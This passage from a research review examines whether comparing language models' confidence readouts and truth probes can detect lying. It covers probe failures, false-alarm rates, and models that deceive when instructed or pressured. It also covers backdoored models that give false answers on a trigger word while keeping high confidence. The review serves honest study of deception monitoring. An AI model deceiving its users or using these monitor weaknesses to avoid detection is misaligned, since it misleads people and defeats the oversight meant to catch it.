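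This is a serious problem for a fixed alarm threshold. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when verbalized confidence exceeds token probability by more than 0.5, and a model answers the bridge question with a verbalized confidence of 0.85. Kim and Kang's average token probability after the original prompt was 0.73, which would give a gap of 0.12 and no alarm. Their average after the bare question was 0.15, which would give a gap of 0.70 and set off the alarm. The monitor could calculate a new mean and standard deviation for each prompt, but this would correct only the level of the scores. AUROC depends only on their order, so its rise from 0.568 to 0.757 means the prompt also changed how the answers ranked.

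An answer's score can also depend on the prompt that produced it. When scored under the prompt that asks for a guess and a probability, an answer the model had generated under that prompt scored 0.187 higher than its answer to the same question under a different prompt. When the two answers were scored after the bare question, their scores differed by only 0.008. A monitor that rescores old answers under a new prompt therefore needs a baseline of answers rescored in the same way.

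Results on multiple-choice questions were less sensitive. When the model saw the options and replied with a letter, the AUROC comparison shifted by 0.043 on average, and which signal scored higher never changed. The calibration comparison shifted by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on the two question sets.

Verbalized confidence changes with the wording of an answer and with remarks made before the task. Kim and Kang supplied answers for models to rate, and on trivia questions, replacing one correct form of an answer with another raised confidence by 0.114. Across all question sets, the models rated correct answers only 0.056 higher than plausible wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues placed a short remark before the task and measured the correlation between verbalized confidence and token probability in three models. The correlation was 0.266 without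 a remark, 0.178 after an irrelevant one, 0.146 after criticism and 0.130 after praise. Verbalized confidence rose slightly after all three kinds of remark. Telling the models to make their confidence reflect their internal probabilities had no significant effect. Real users often praise and complain, so an honest baseline that leaves out such conversations would be too narrow.

### One internal state or two

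The two readouts could be imperfect measurements of one internal state, or they could come from two separate states. If they share a state, the relation between them in honest use is more likely to hold on new tasks, but manipulation is also more likely to move both readouts, which could make it harder to detect by comparing them. If the states are separate, manipulation could more easily move one readout alone, but there is less reason to expect a stable relation between the two.

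Kumaran and colleagues looked for a shared source of verbalized confidence and token probability in Gemma 3 27B. Linear probes on the hidden state at the last token before the answer, after the question and options, explained up to 39 percent of the variance in verbalized confidence and, at the same layer, 58 percent of the variance in calibrated token probability. The hidden state explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in verbalized confidence than token probability alone did, so the two readouts shared only about 12 of the 39 points. Adding either readout to the hidden state improved the prediction of the other by at most 0.3 points. Activations from the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted neither readout.

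Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both readouts are lossy measurements of a richer internal state. The evidence fits that view but doesn't establish it. A hidden state consists of thousands of numbers, so it can hold two unrelated quantities, and a probe could predict both. Their own model of the process has two "partially dissociable" components, one tied to generating the answer and one to evaluating it. Whether to call this one state with two parts or two states is partly a matter of definition. The small overlap matters more for a monitor.

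Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, make a stronger case for separation. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it expresses. Each probe's weights define a direction in the model's hidden states. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For these probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. They report the same pattern in Llama and Mistral models and conclude that a model probably represents its chance of being correct separately from the confidence it expresses.

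However, probes whose directions are at right angles can still give correlated readouts. Suppose one probe reads only the first number in a hidden state and the other reads only the second. Their cosine is 0, but if those two numbers correlate at 0.9 across questions, so do the probes' outputs. Noise in the weights also pushes the cosine towards zero when there are thousands of dimensions. The two probes were also trained on different prompts, one on prompts for only an answer and the other on prompts for only a confidence rating. The geometry is therefore weaker evidence for two states than the low correlations between the readouts.

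Miao and Ungar also calculated an accuracy direction and a confidence direction, each by subtracting the average hidden state of low-scoring cases from that of high-scoring ones. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. This is more worrying for a baseline than their first result, because verbalized confidence is usually collected in the same reply as the answer, which may undermine the relation the monitor relies on.

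Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, argue that a model's verbalized confidence depends on how much variation there is among the alternatives it writes out while reasoning, and that it has no hidden confidence to report. They asked DeepSeek R1-32B 270 questions and varied how long it reasoned before answering. With no reasoning, its verbalized confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56, while semantic entropy from ten samples reached 0.88. Longer reasoning brought verbalized confidence close to 0.88, even on factual questions where it did not improve accuracy. A second model given only the reasoning could reconstruct very similar confidence values.

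Other models' hidden states contain more information than this account suggests. In Cacioli's experiment, probes on Gemma reached an AUROC of up to 0.837 for correctness, compared with 0.554 for verbalized confidence, even though the model had done no reasoning. The hidden states therefore contained information that the model did not express. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) supports this. After calibration training, Llama 3 8B gave low verbalized confidence to many wrong answers that had previously received high confidence, mainly because its late layers changed how they turned hidden states into a score.

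Models seem to hold several signals about their own reliability that overlap a little, and verbalized confidence seems to use them poorly. A better test would alter one signal inside the model and measure both token probability and verbalized confidence. Kumaran and colleagues made this kind of change for token probability, and Miao and Ungar did so for verbalized confidence, but neither experiment shows whether a single change shifts both readouts together.

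### When repeated samples agree with the other readouts

Sampling consistency and verbalized confidence agree most on short factual questions. Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per question from ten base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They then correlated verbalized confidence with semantic entropy, reversing the sign of the entropy so that higher values meant more consistent answers. On trivia, the correlations for the instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 and averaged 0.40, while those for the base models averaged 0.19. On questions about a passage, asked as part of a conversation, the average was 0.08 for the instruction-tuned models and −0.03 for the base models.

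The low figures probably understate the relation somewhat. Five samples give only a rough estimate of entropy, and the example answers in the prompts had random confidence scores, which may have led the models to write random scores too. But Ji and colleagues' correlations between semantic entropy and doubt in a model's wording were also close to zero on one set of questions.

Two readouts can also be equally good at spotting errors and still disagree about individual answers. When Podolak and Verma gave verbalized confidence and semantic entropy about the same number of tokens, their AUROCs on factual questions were 0.84 and 0.89. A disagreement score measures how closely the two agree on each question, which we can't infer from these AUROCs.

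Samples can agree and still be wrong, because they all come from the same model with the same mistaken belief, and more sampling can repeat the error without exposing it. This happened with several wrong answers in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test. Cacioli's data suggest that sampling rarely changes whether a small model is right. Gemma answered 48.2 percent of 2,000 trivia questions correctly in all ten samples and 36.5 percent in none, though its wrong answers to a question may have differed from each other.

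Repeated honest errors are less of a problem for lie detection than for catching mistakes. A model with a firm but false belief should look confident on every readout, so comparing the readouts should not flag it. Honest cases are harder when the model's sampled answers vary but its verbalized confidence stays high, because the readouts then disagree without any deception.

### The measured pairs

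The table lists every pair of the five readouts. Values are per-question correlations unless the table gives another measure, and semantic entropy has its sign reversed.

| Pair | Measured association | Models | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability and verbalized confidence | 0.135 on average | 30 open models (Zhang and colleagues) | Eight classification tasks |
| Same pair, token probability calibrated | 0.32 to 0.43 | GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B (Kumaran and colleagues) | Factual questions with four options |
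| Same pair, for parts of an answer | −0.07 to 0.16 (average rank correlations) | Aya23, Llama 3 70B (Marashian and colleagues) | Translation |
| Verbalized confidence and semantic entropy | 0.15 to 0.59 | Ten instruction-tuned models (Zhang and colleagues) | Trivia |
| Same pair | −0.02 to 0.25 | The same ten models | Questions in conversation |
| Doubt in wording and semantic entropy | 0.05 to 0.59 | Llama 3.1 8B (Ji and colleagues) | Three sets of factual questions |
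| Probe and sampling consistency | No good measurement; a probe correlated at 0.80 with the share of correct samples, which requires the answer key | Qwen2.5-7B (Miao and Ungar) | Question answering |
| Probe and token probability | No good measurement for truth probes; R² of 0.58 for a probe trained to predict token probability | Gemma 3 27B (Kumaran and colleagues) | Factual questions with four options |
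| Probe and verbalized confidence | No good measurement for truth probes; R² of 0.39 for a probe trained to predict verbalized confidence | Gemma 3 27B (Kumaran and colleagues) | Factual questions with four options |
| Token probability and sampling consistency | No good measurement | | |
| P(True) and each of the other four | No good measurement | | |

Truth probes and token probability are one of the pairs whose agreement hasn't been measured well. This matters because the liar in the bridge example stood out through a disagreement between those two readouts. Kumaran and colleagues' study doesn't measure their agreement, because each of its probes learned to predict the readout it was compared with. A truth probe could track token probability more or less closely than those probes tracked their readouts.

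### Whether a stable honest baseline exists

The first premise is well supported for token probability and verbalized confidence. Neither can replace the other, and in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the other. The second premise is much weaker, because no single baseline for honest behavior applies to models in general, or even to one model across its ordinary tasks.

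A narrow baseline is more realistic. The best candidate is one version of a large instruction-tuned model that answers factual questions with fixed options under a fixed prompt, with token probabilities calibrated and verbalized confidence collected in a separate call. Kumaran and colleagues' four models behaved fairly alike under those conditions. Short-answer trivia questions are a second candidate for comparing verbalized confidence with semantic entropy, but the correlation differs so much between models that each would need its own baseline. In translation and conversational questions, the readouts are only weakly related. None of the correlations in the table comes from a current frontier model.

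Even with the narrow baseline, a monitor that has learned a stable joint distribution of two weakly related readouts will have difficulty telling an unusual combination from ordinary scatter. The four correlations of 0.32 to 0.43 all lie below 0.5, the level above which a simple difference between readouts detects more than a single readout does. Some combinations of model, task and prompt, such as Qwen2.5-14B on paraphrases, exceed that level. A monitor would have to take measurements to find them, and repeat the measurements whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of question changed.

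## Why disagreement arises without any deception

Readouts that are only weakly related in honest use will often disagree about honest answers, so a probe contradicting a model's answer does not by itself show that the model is hiding the truth. Some researchers first took such disagreement as a sign of lying after experiments in which probes answered factual questions slightly more accurately than the models' own outputs. Liu and colleagues examined the individual disagreements in 2023 and found that most had other explanations.

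### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to an answer with a probe's estimate that the answer was correct. Suppose the question is whether the Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1913, and the correct answer is "no". In a confabulation, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, while the probe gives it about 0.5. In what they call heterogeneity, the probe and the model's output are each accurate on questions where the other is uncertain. The probe might be accurate about bridges, for example, and the output about kings. In a confident contradiction, the model gives "yes" 0.95 and the probe gives it 0.05. They call this last category "deception", in quotation marks, because they consider such a contradiction necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

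They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early open models, on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ), and true and false statements written by crowd workers (CREAK). For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the last layer's final hidden state. The probe was more accurate than the model's output in all six combinations of model and dataset, by about 1 percentage point on BoolQ, 3 to 5 on SciQ and 12 to 21 on CREAK.

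If hidden knowledge explained these margins, many of the disagreements should have been confident contradictions. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, and the output was right in nearly as many of them as the probe was. Only CREAK had a substantial number, but the probe also made many confident errors there, and the models' outputs were only 50 to 51 percent accurate, which is about chance. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and thought a better one would probably change the CREAK results, so the contradictions there are weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

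Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to calibration. The probe learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When they trained GPT2-XL on such examples, its output beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Stephen Casper, presenting these results in a talk, also attributed the probes' advantage to this difference in training. The gain from averaging the probe's and the model's outputs also supports this explanation, because adding the model's output should not have helped if the probe had simply recovered a truth that the model was withholding. For GPT-J, however, that gain was only 0.2 points on BoolQ and 0.3 on CREAK.

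### What later models add

GPT2-XL and GPT-J are far weaker than current models and were not trained to act as assistants. Later work on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters found more cases in which a model encodes the right answer but gives a wrong one, again with no apparent reason to lie.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions and measured how often different scores ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A probe did better than every score based on output probabilities, including P(True), by 40 percent on average. The margin was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this pattern to limits in how models generate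 text, although deliberate lying might also produce it.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for errors on questions that a model could answer. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it consistently gave the right answer to a direct question, then asked again with harmless changes to the prompt. Between 9 and 43 percent of the resulting errors came with high certainty. To check that the models had this knowledge, they adjusted the models' activations to favour correct answers. This removed up to 22 percent of errors on known facts but less than 8 percent on unknown ones. The experiment does not show that the model represented its answer as false while giving it, which a lie would require. Moustafa and colleagues and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) argue that earlier research often failed to distinguish honest errors from deception.

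However, hidden states don't always add much to output signals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), combining the two raised the AUROC for spotting errors by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama on multiple-choice questions. On a task about whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were below 0.005, partly because the output signals were already close to perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. Its explanation is that whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and a model need not represent that.

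### Honest cases that look like lies

A model can sound confident when it is unsure. A confabulating model might answer 1934 and state a confidence of 0.95, while a truth probe gives 0.5. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, blocked a model's attention to the subject of each question to see whether its answer depended on what it had learned about that subject. By this test, 84 percent of Llama 3 8B's errors were closer to guesses. Standard detectors separated these errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. A probe that detects guesses this well makes false alarms more likely, because it will give guesses low values even when the model's tone stays confident.

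**A probe may have learned a surface cue.** The remaining errors in Cheang and colleagues' data came from real but misleading associations. A model that links Barack Obama with Chicago can correctly complete a sentence about where he studied and wrongly complete one about where he was born. The hidden states in the two cases look much alike, and the detectors' AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.69. Probes can also learn the wrong cue from their training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier probes on questions where the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right one broke it. For example, the model had to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the probes ranked the answers backwards, with AUROCs of 0.03 to 0.39 on Llama 3.3 70B. Such a probe might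 flag a correct "(1931)" because of its round brackets.

Liu and colleagues would class that case as a probe error. They could separate probe errors from "deception" because they had the correct answers. In both cases the model gives a confident answer and the probe classifies it as wrong with high confidence, so a monitor without the correct answers cannot use these signals to tell the cases apart. The risk of mistaking a probe error for deception grows when the monitor is used on a new task, because Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that error-detecting probes generalise only across tasks that need similar skills.

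A user may ask a model to role-play Charles Darwin, who believed things now known to be false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that such prompts change what a model says but have little effect on its internal representation of truth. The answer is confident and the probe value is low, as with the liar in the bridge example, but the user who asked for Darwin isn't misled. Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately count this as a lie because users see the same false content either way, but a definition that requires an intent to mislead would exclude it.

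Probes do not reliably separate true from false statements during role-play either. Most of the probes von Klinski and colleagues tested had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 when the false answers followed a character's prompt and the true answers followed an ordinary assistant's prompt. When both followed the character's prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33, so the earlier scores had partly reflected the difference between the prompts.

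A long conversation can have a similar effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed a discussion of machine consciousness to Gemma 3 27B. By the end, a probe for factuality ranked false answers on that topic above true ones, while its ranking of basic science answers stayed about the same. If the model then gave a true answer about itself, the probe would contradict it.

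Comparing a model's uncertainty signals should not flag a false belief that the model holds firmly, but it can be hard to show that a belief is sincere. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. An instruction to stop role-playing almost always worked with the more theatrical prompts of the MASK benchmark. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, someone who compared Gemini's claim to be Qwen with its usual answer would wrongly record a lie.

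Documents can change a model's answers in the same way. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three models misleading passages about questions the models had mostly answered correctly. On the questions where the answers became mostly wrong, an uncertainty measure based on token scores tended to fall. If a probe still reflected the original fact, it would contradict an answer the model had simply taken from the passage.

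Training can also shift a model's internal representation of truth only partway. Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. They scaled a truth probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. In Llama 3.3 70B, the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators rose by 0.28 after such training. When challenged, the model defended false statements 56 percent of the time. A probe could therefore rate a claim as false even though the model stands by it, and it is unclear whether such a claim is a lie or a belief.

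### Whether a probe reads belief at all

In all these cases, we assume that a truth probe measures something like belief. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, two philosophers argue that it may not. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences they can label with confidence, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed or appearing in textbooks. A probe that learned "true and commonly believed" would pass the usual tests. The philosophers trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. Performance stayed poor when the philosophers added the affirmative versions of the test sentences and some other negations to the training data.

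Training penalises a probe for inaccurate probabilities, so it learns to map whatever the hidden state contains to numbers that fit the labels. Those numbers are not the model's degree of belief, so a token probability of 0.96 and a probe value of 0.12 are not two measurements of the same belief. Standardising both against an honest baseline makes their scales comparable, but does not show that they measure the same thing.

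Better training data can answer part of the objection. Von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the prompt demanded a false answer, so that answering truthfully no longer always meant obeying the prompt. Their new probe scored 1.00 on the formatting test and on two tests of other misleading cues, and 0.98 when true and false answers shared the same character prompt. But with Gemma 4, one older probe was nearly perfect on the same first three tests and scored only 0.17 with shared prompts, so a probe that passes tests for known cues may still rely on an unknown one.

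A more basic doubt is whether models have beliefs to read. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that being trained to predict words does not rule out having beliefs, because tracking what is true may help a model predict, and it treats the question as largely empirical. Smith and colleagues take a pragmatic view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behaviour. Such a belief need not correspond to any internal state that a probe could find. As an extreme case, they imagine a model that is only a table of stored replies, some of which might look like strategic lies even though nothing inside the table marks them as lies.

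A detector can be useful even if the question of what belief is remains unsettled. Von Klinski and colleagues define a "default belief" as the answer an ordinary assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. Researchers can test whether a high disagreement score predicts a departure from that answer. This is enough for a monitor that sends suspicious answers to a person for checking, but not for one whose alarms would lead to something as serious as pausing a model's deployment. Smith and colleagues argue that such steps need evidence that the detector works on strategic deception, and that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

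### How many alarms would be lies

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and the detector catches 90 percent of lies and flags 1 percent of honest answers. In 100,000 answers there are 100 lies, and the detector catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. So 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8 percent, are for actual lies.

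This calculation assumes that all honest answers are equally likely to be flagged, but a detector based on disagreement will flag confident confabulations more often. The table keeps the 1 percent rate for other honest answers and varies the number of confabulations. All values are invented.

| Confabulations per 100,000 answers | Share of them flagged | All false alarms | Share of alarms that are lies |
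|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 999 | 8.3% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 1,949 | 4.4% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 3,449 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,899 | 1.5% |

Including confabulations in the honest baseline would bring the overall false positive rate back to 1 percent, but this would require a stricter threshold. In the third row, the share of lies caught would then fall from 90 to about 65 percent, assuming the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread.

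A second check could examine only the flagged answers. Suppose it correctly keeps 90 percent of the lies that reach it, or 81 of the 90. For at least half of the final alarms to be lies, it could let through at most 81 false alarms, which is 8 percent of those in the first row of the table and 2.3 percent of those in the third. For at least nine in ten to be lies, it could let through at most nine, or 0.26 percent of those in the third row. The check would have to reach these rates on answers that the first detector wrongly flagged, so another probe trained on similar data would probably not be enough.

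Looking up the facts would remove only some of the false alarms. If the confabulations in the third row are all false and the other honest answers are all true, a perfect fact-check removes 949 false alarms and leaves 2,500 confabulations alongside the 90 lies, so 97 percent of the remaining alarms are still false alarms for lying. The original detector was already useful for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers, since 73 percent of its alarms were for false statements.

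The monitor could separate lies from confabulations by repeating the question several times in a fresh conversation, much as Ren and colleagues do to establish what a model believes. A model that was guessing should give varying years, while one that had lied might return to 1931. Half of the final alarms would be lies only if the check mistook no more than about 3 percent of confabulations for lies. The check would miss a model that keeps up its lie in the new conversation. It would also misclassify as lies the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, because the models in that study consistently gave the right answer when asked directly.

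## What the readouts show when a model is told or pressed to lie

The third premise is that lying changes some readouts and not others. Testing it requires answers that are lies rather than mistakes. Researchers can get these by instructing a model to say something false, or by putting it in a situation that rewards misleading someone, such as advertising a counterfeit handbag. Instructed lies are easier to collect and label, but lies told under pressure are closer to what a monitor would need to detect in practice.

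### Belief and commitment

*Confidently Deceptive* covers both kinds. The researchers had three open models, Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B, answer a question and then rate the answer twice. Belief, a form of verbalized confidence, is the model's rating of how likely the answer is to be factually correct. Commitment is its rating of how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not the answer is true. The researchers converted each ten-step rating to a number from 0.05 to 0.95. The belief-commitment gap is commitment minus belief. A model that lies about the bridge might rate "1913" at 0.05 for belief and 0.65 for commitment, a gap of 0.60.

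The questions came from three benchmarks: ThoughtCrime (100 ethical dilemmas with two options each), DeceptionBench (300 scenarios with conflicting motives) and MASK (334 items). Each model answered under five prompts. A neutral prompt asked only for an answer, and a persuasive one asked for the correct answer, delivered as convincingly as possible. The other three asked for an incorrect answer that was stated plainly, made to appear honest, or made to appear both honest and completely certain. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, then judged whether each response was deceptive, based on the reasoning and the answer with both ratings removed.

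When the prompt asked for a falsehood, stated plainly or made to appear honest, belief in the deceptive answers averaged 0.05 to 0.12, and commitment averaged 0.21 to 0.52. The liar in the bridge example stated a confidence of 0.95, but these models gave their lies low ratings when asked specifically about truth. They did so even when the prompt told them to report the highest confidence they could justify. On the ethical dilemmas, that instruction raised Qwen's commitment from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief went from 0.07 to 0.05.

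The models showed a similar but weaker pattern when they lied without being told to. Under the neutral prompt, the judge found deception in 47 percent of Qwen's answers and 57 percent of GLM's on DeceptionBench, and in 27 percent and 22 percent on MASK. In all eight combinations of model (Qwen or GLM), benchmark and prompt (neutral or persuasive), the average gap was positive for deceptive answers (0.03 to 0.31) and negative for other answers (−0.17 to −0.001). DeepSeek-R1 showed the same reversal. GPT-OSS rarely deceived without an instruction, and when it did, its belief usually stayed high, averaging between 0.67 and 0.78.

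Annotators compared pairs of deceptive answers without seeing the ratings, and in 37 of 47 comparisons they chose the answer with higher commitment as more likely to influence them. Training Qwen to choose the unethical option in about 22,000 dilemmas raised its commitment on the other two benchmarks by about 0.10 under the neutral prompt but barely changed its average belief.

### What the belief rating measures

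The judge's labels limit what these results can show. They agreed well with human annotators' labels (an F1 score of 0.92 for deceptive answers), but less well with those of three other models, which gave the same label in 70 to 82 percent of cases. The judge also read the model's reasoning, which sometimes effectively stated the rating. For example, GPT-OSS reasoned that its article about birds being government drones was "definitely incorrect" before rating it. The label and the rating therefore both drew on the same reasoning, which probably makes belief look like a better detector than it would be for a model that did not write down its doubts.

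The question about truth also fits some answers poorly. When asked how to make customers believe a counterfeit was authentic, Qwen proposed describing the product's luxurious look without naming a brand. It rated this answer 0.05 for factual correctness and 0.75 for defensibility. The answer is a sales plan, which is neither true nor false, so the low correctness rating may instead reflect that the plan is objectionable or that it would mislead customers.

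A model might also give a low rating only because its prompt had asked for a falsehood. To check this, the researchers showed each model its question and answer again in a fresh conversation, without the original instruction or ratings. Qwen and GLM's average belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for lies that no prompt had asked for, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for other answers. Qwen and GPT-OSS still rated their instructed lies about ethical dilemmas at 0.05. On the other two benchmarks, removing the instruction usually raised belief, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27.

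The researchers also measured P(True) in the same fresh conversations, and it supported this result for Qwen but not for GLM. On DeceptionBench under the neutral prompt, Qwen's P(True) averaged 0.43 for deceptive answers and 0.73 for other answers, while GLM's averaged 0.89 and 0.93. GLM's verbal ratings separated the two groups more, at 0.56 and 0.81. Two ways of asking the same model whether an answer is correct can therefore give very different results, even when the model isn't told to lie.

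The fresh conversation still contained the answer, so the model could have found it implausible when reading it. A lie requires more, because the model must represent the statement as false while making it. The researchers looked for this representation in Qwen and GPT-OSS. They trained probes on each model's activations as it judged whether an answer was deceptive, and these probes reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. The same probes did no better than random directions on activations from when the model wrote the answer. But random directions did fairly well, so the test could have missed a real signal. These models may assess the truth of some deceptive answers only when asked.

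### Low belief beats the gap

A monitor would do better without commitment, even though the positive gap in deceptive answers seems to favor comparing readouts. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating deceptive answers from others when no prompt had asked for a falsehood.

| Score | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
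| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |
| Commitment minus belief | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.705 | 0.819 |
| Low P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Commitment minus P(True) | 0.616 | 0.809 | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| Low token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

Low belief did better than the gap in all four cases, though the margin was clear only for Qwen on DeceptionBench. P(True) alone also did better in every case than the difference between commitment and P(True). The gap and the difference therefore each lost information that one of their parts contained.

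Much of this loss comes from subtracting commitment from belief. In Qwen's deceptive answers on DeceptionBench, belief was 0.46 lower than in its other answers, but commitment was also 0.18 lower, so the subtraction cancelled part of the signal and left a shift of 0.28. For GLM on the same benchmark, commitment was only 0.02 lower, so little cancelled. The gap still did no better than belief, which suggests that subtracting commitment added about as much noise as it removed. The study tested only plain subtraction. A residual score, with a weight fitted to honest answers, might avoid some of the loss.

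Comparing stated with token-based confidence worked even less well. The researchers standardised commitment and token probability against each model's non-deceptive answers under the neutral prompt, then subtracted token probability from commitment. This is the difference score described earlier without its final scaling. For lies that no prompt had asked for, the average ranged from −0.54 for Qwen to +0.80 for GPT-OSS, both on DeceptionBench. A monitor that flagged answers whose commitment exceeded their token probability would therefore have been checking for the wrong sign in Qwen. The prompt that demanded certainty raised the score by 0.5 to 3.5 compared with the one that asked the models only to appear honest, because it changed how firmly they said they would defend their answers.

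Part of the problem may be that the researchers averaged token probability over the whole response, including the reasoning, which often ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens. A lie about a single year would barely change that average. Where they could locate the answer's tokens, they also averaged those separately, but the effect of lying still varied by model. On the ethical dilemmas, the answer's average in Qwen fell from 0.97 under the neutral prompt to 0.79 under the prompt for an honest-seeming falsehood, while it stayed at about 0.97 in GPT-OSS and 0.94 in GLM.

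These results support the third premise but weaken the case for using disagreement between readouts as a signal. Lying did affect the readouts unequally, since belief fell much further than commitment and token probability did not respond consistently. But this unequal response was useful mainly because belief fell, which a monitor can detect from that readout alone. The study does not report the difference between belief and token probability, but it would probably vary for the same reason.

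A second readout might still help distinguish lies from honest doubt. An honest model guessing the bridge's year should also report low belief, but it should be unlikely to defend its guess, so its gap should be small. Low belief alone would flag both the guess and the lie. The AUROCs in the table don't test this, because they compare deceptive answers with all other answers, not with honest guesses specifically.

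### Backdoors that leave belief high

Low belief can detect a false answer only if the model rates that answer as unlikely. The researchers tested this limit on backdoored models, which other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger. The trigger was a woman's name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. In six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger, the model followed the trigger reliably enough and gave usable ratings. These six combinations produced 877 false answers with a commitment rating.

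Average belief in these false answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, far above the 0.05 to 0.12 for instructed lies. It was highest in the two models that responded to a woman's name, at 0.84 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-72B. In that Qwen model, the AUROC for separating false answers from correct ones was 0.53 for low belief, 0.50 for low commitment and 0.45 for low token probability. All three are close to the 0.50 expected from guessing, so comparing these readouts would have done little to identify the false answers.

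In the other five combinations, token probability often did better than belief, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.98 compared with 0.62 to 0.85. For Qwen2.5-72B with the greeting trigger, however, token probability reached only 0.70, while low belief reached 0.85. Gemma with the name trigger comes closest to the predicted disagreement. It rated its false answers highly, but their average token probability was 0.82, compared with 0.91 for correct answers. A monitor could still have used the low token probability on its own.

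These false answers may not have been lies, though they would still mislead anyone who relied on them. The models' reasoning usually treated the answers as correct, and the judge found deception in only 11 to 25 percent of them. If the backdoor changed what the model represents as true when the trigger is present, the model has no contrary belief for a readout to detect.

### Separating a lie from a wrong answer

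Lies differ from honest, correct answers in both truth and honesty, so comparing the two does not show which difference a detector responds to. If a detector scores the lie "1913" higher than the correct answer "1931", it may be responding to the lie or to any wrong year. Smith and colleagues argue that a detector should look for known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model believes. They would not expect it to flag an outdated answer about an event that happened after the model's training data ended. Testing which difference matters requires a model that gives the same wrong answers without having learned the correct ones.

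*Rift* includes this control. One copy of GPT-2 learned to answer simple factual questions correctly, but wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger word. Another copy, the naive liar, learned only the wrong answers. On 20 facts held out from training, the token count described earlier separated the first copy's lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92 in the smallest GPT-2. It separated those lies from the naive liar's identical wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.97.

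A second measure, residual rank, gave a similar picture. It treats the hidden states for a prompt as a table of numbers and asks how much of the table eight main directions fail to capture:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + … + σₙ)

Here the σ's are the table's singular values in descending order, and each measures the table's extent along one direction. In the smallest GPT-2, residual rank averaged 0.165 for lies, 0.077 for the naive liar's answers and 0.076 for honest answers. *Rift* interprets the higher value for lies as a conflict between the model's knowledge and its output.

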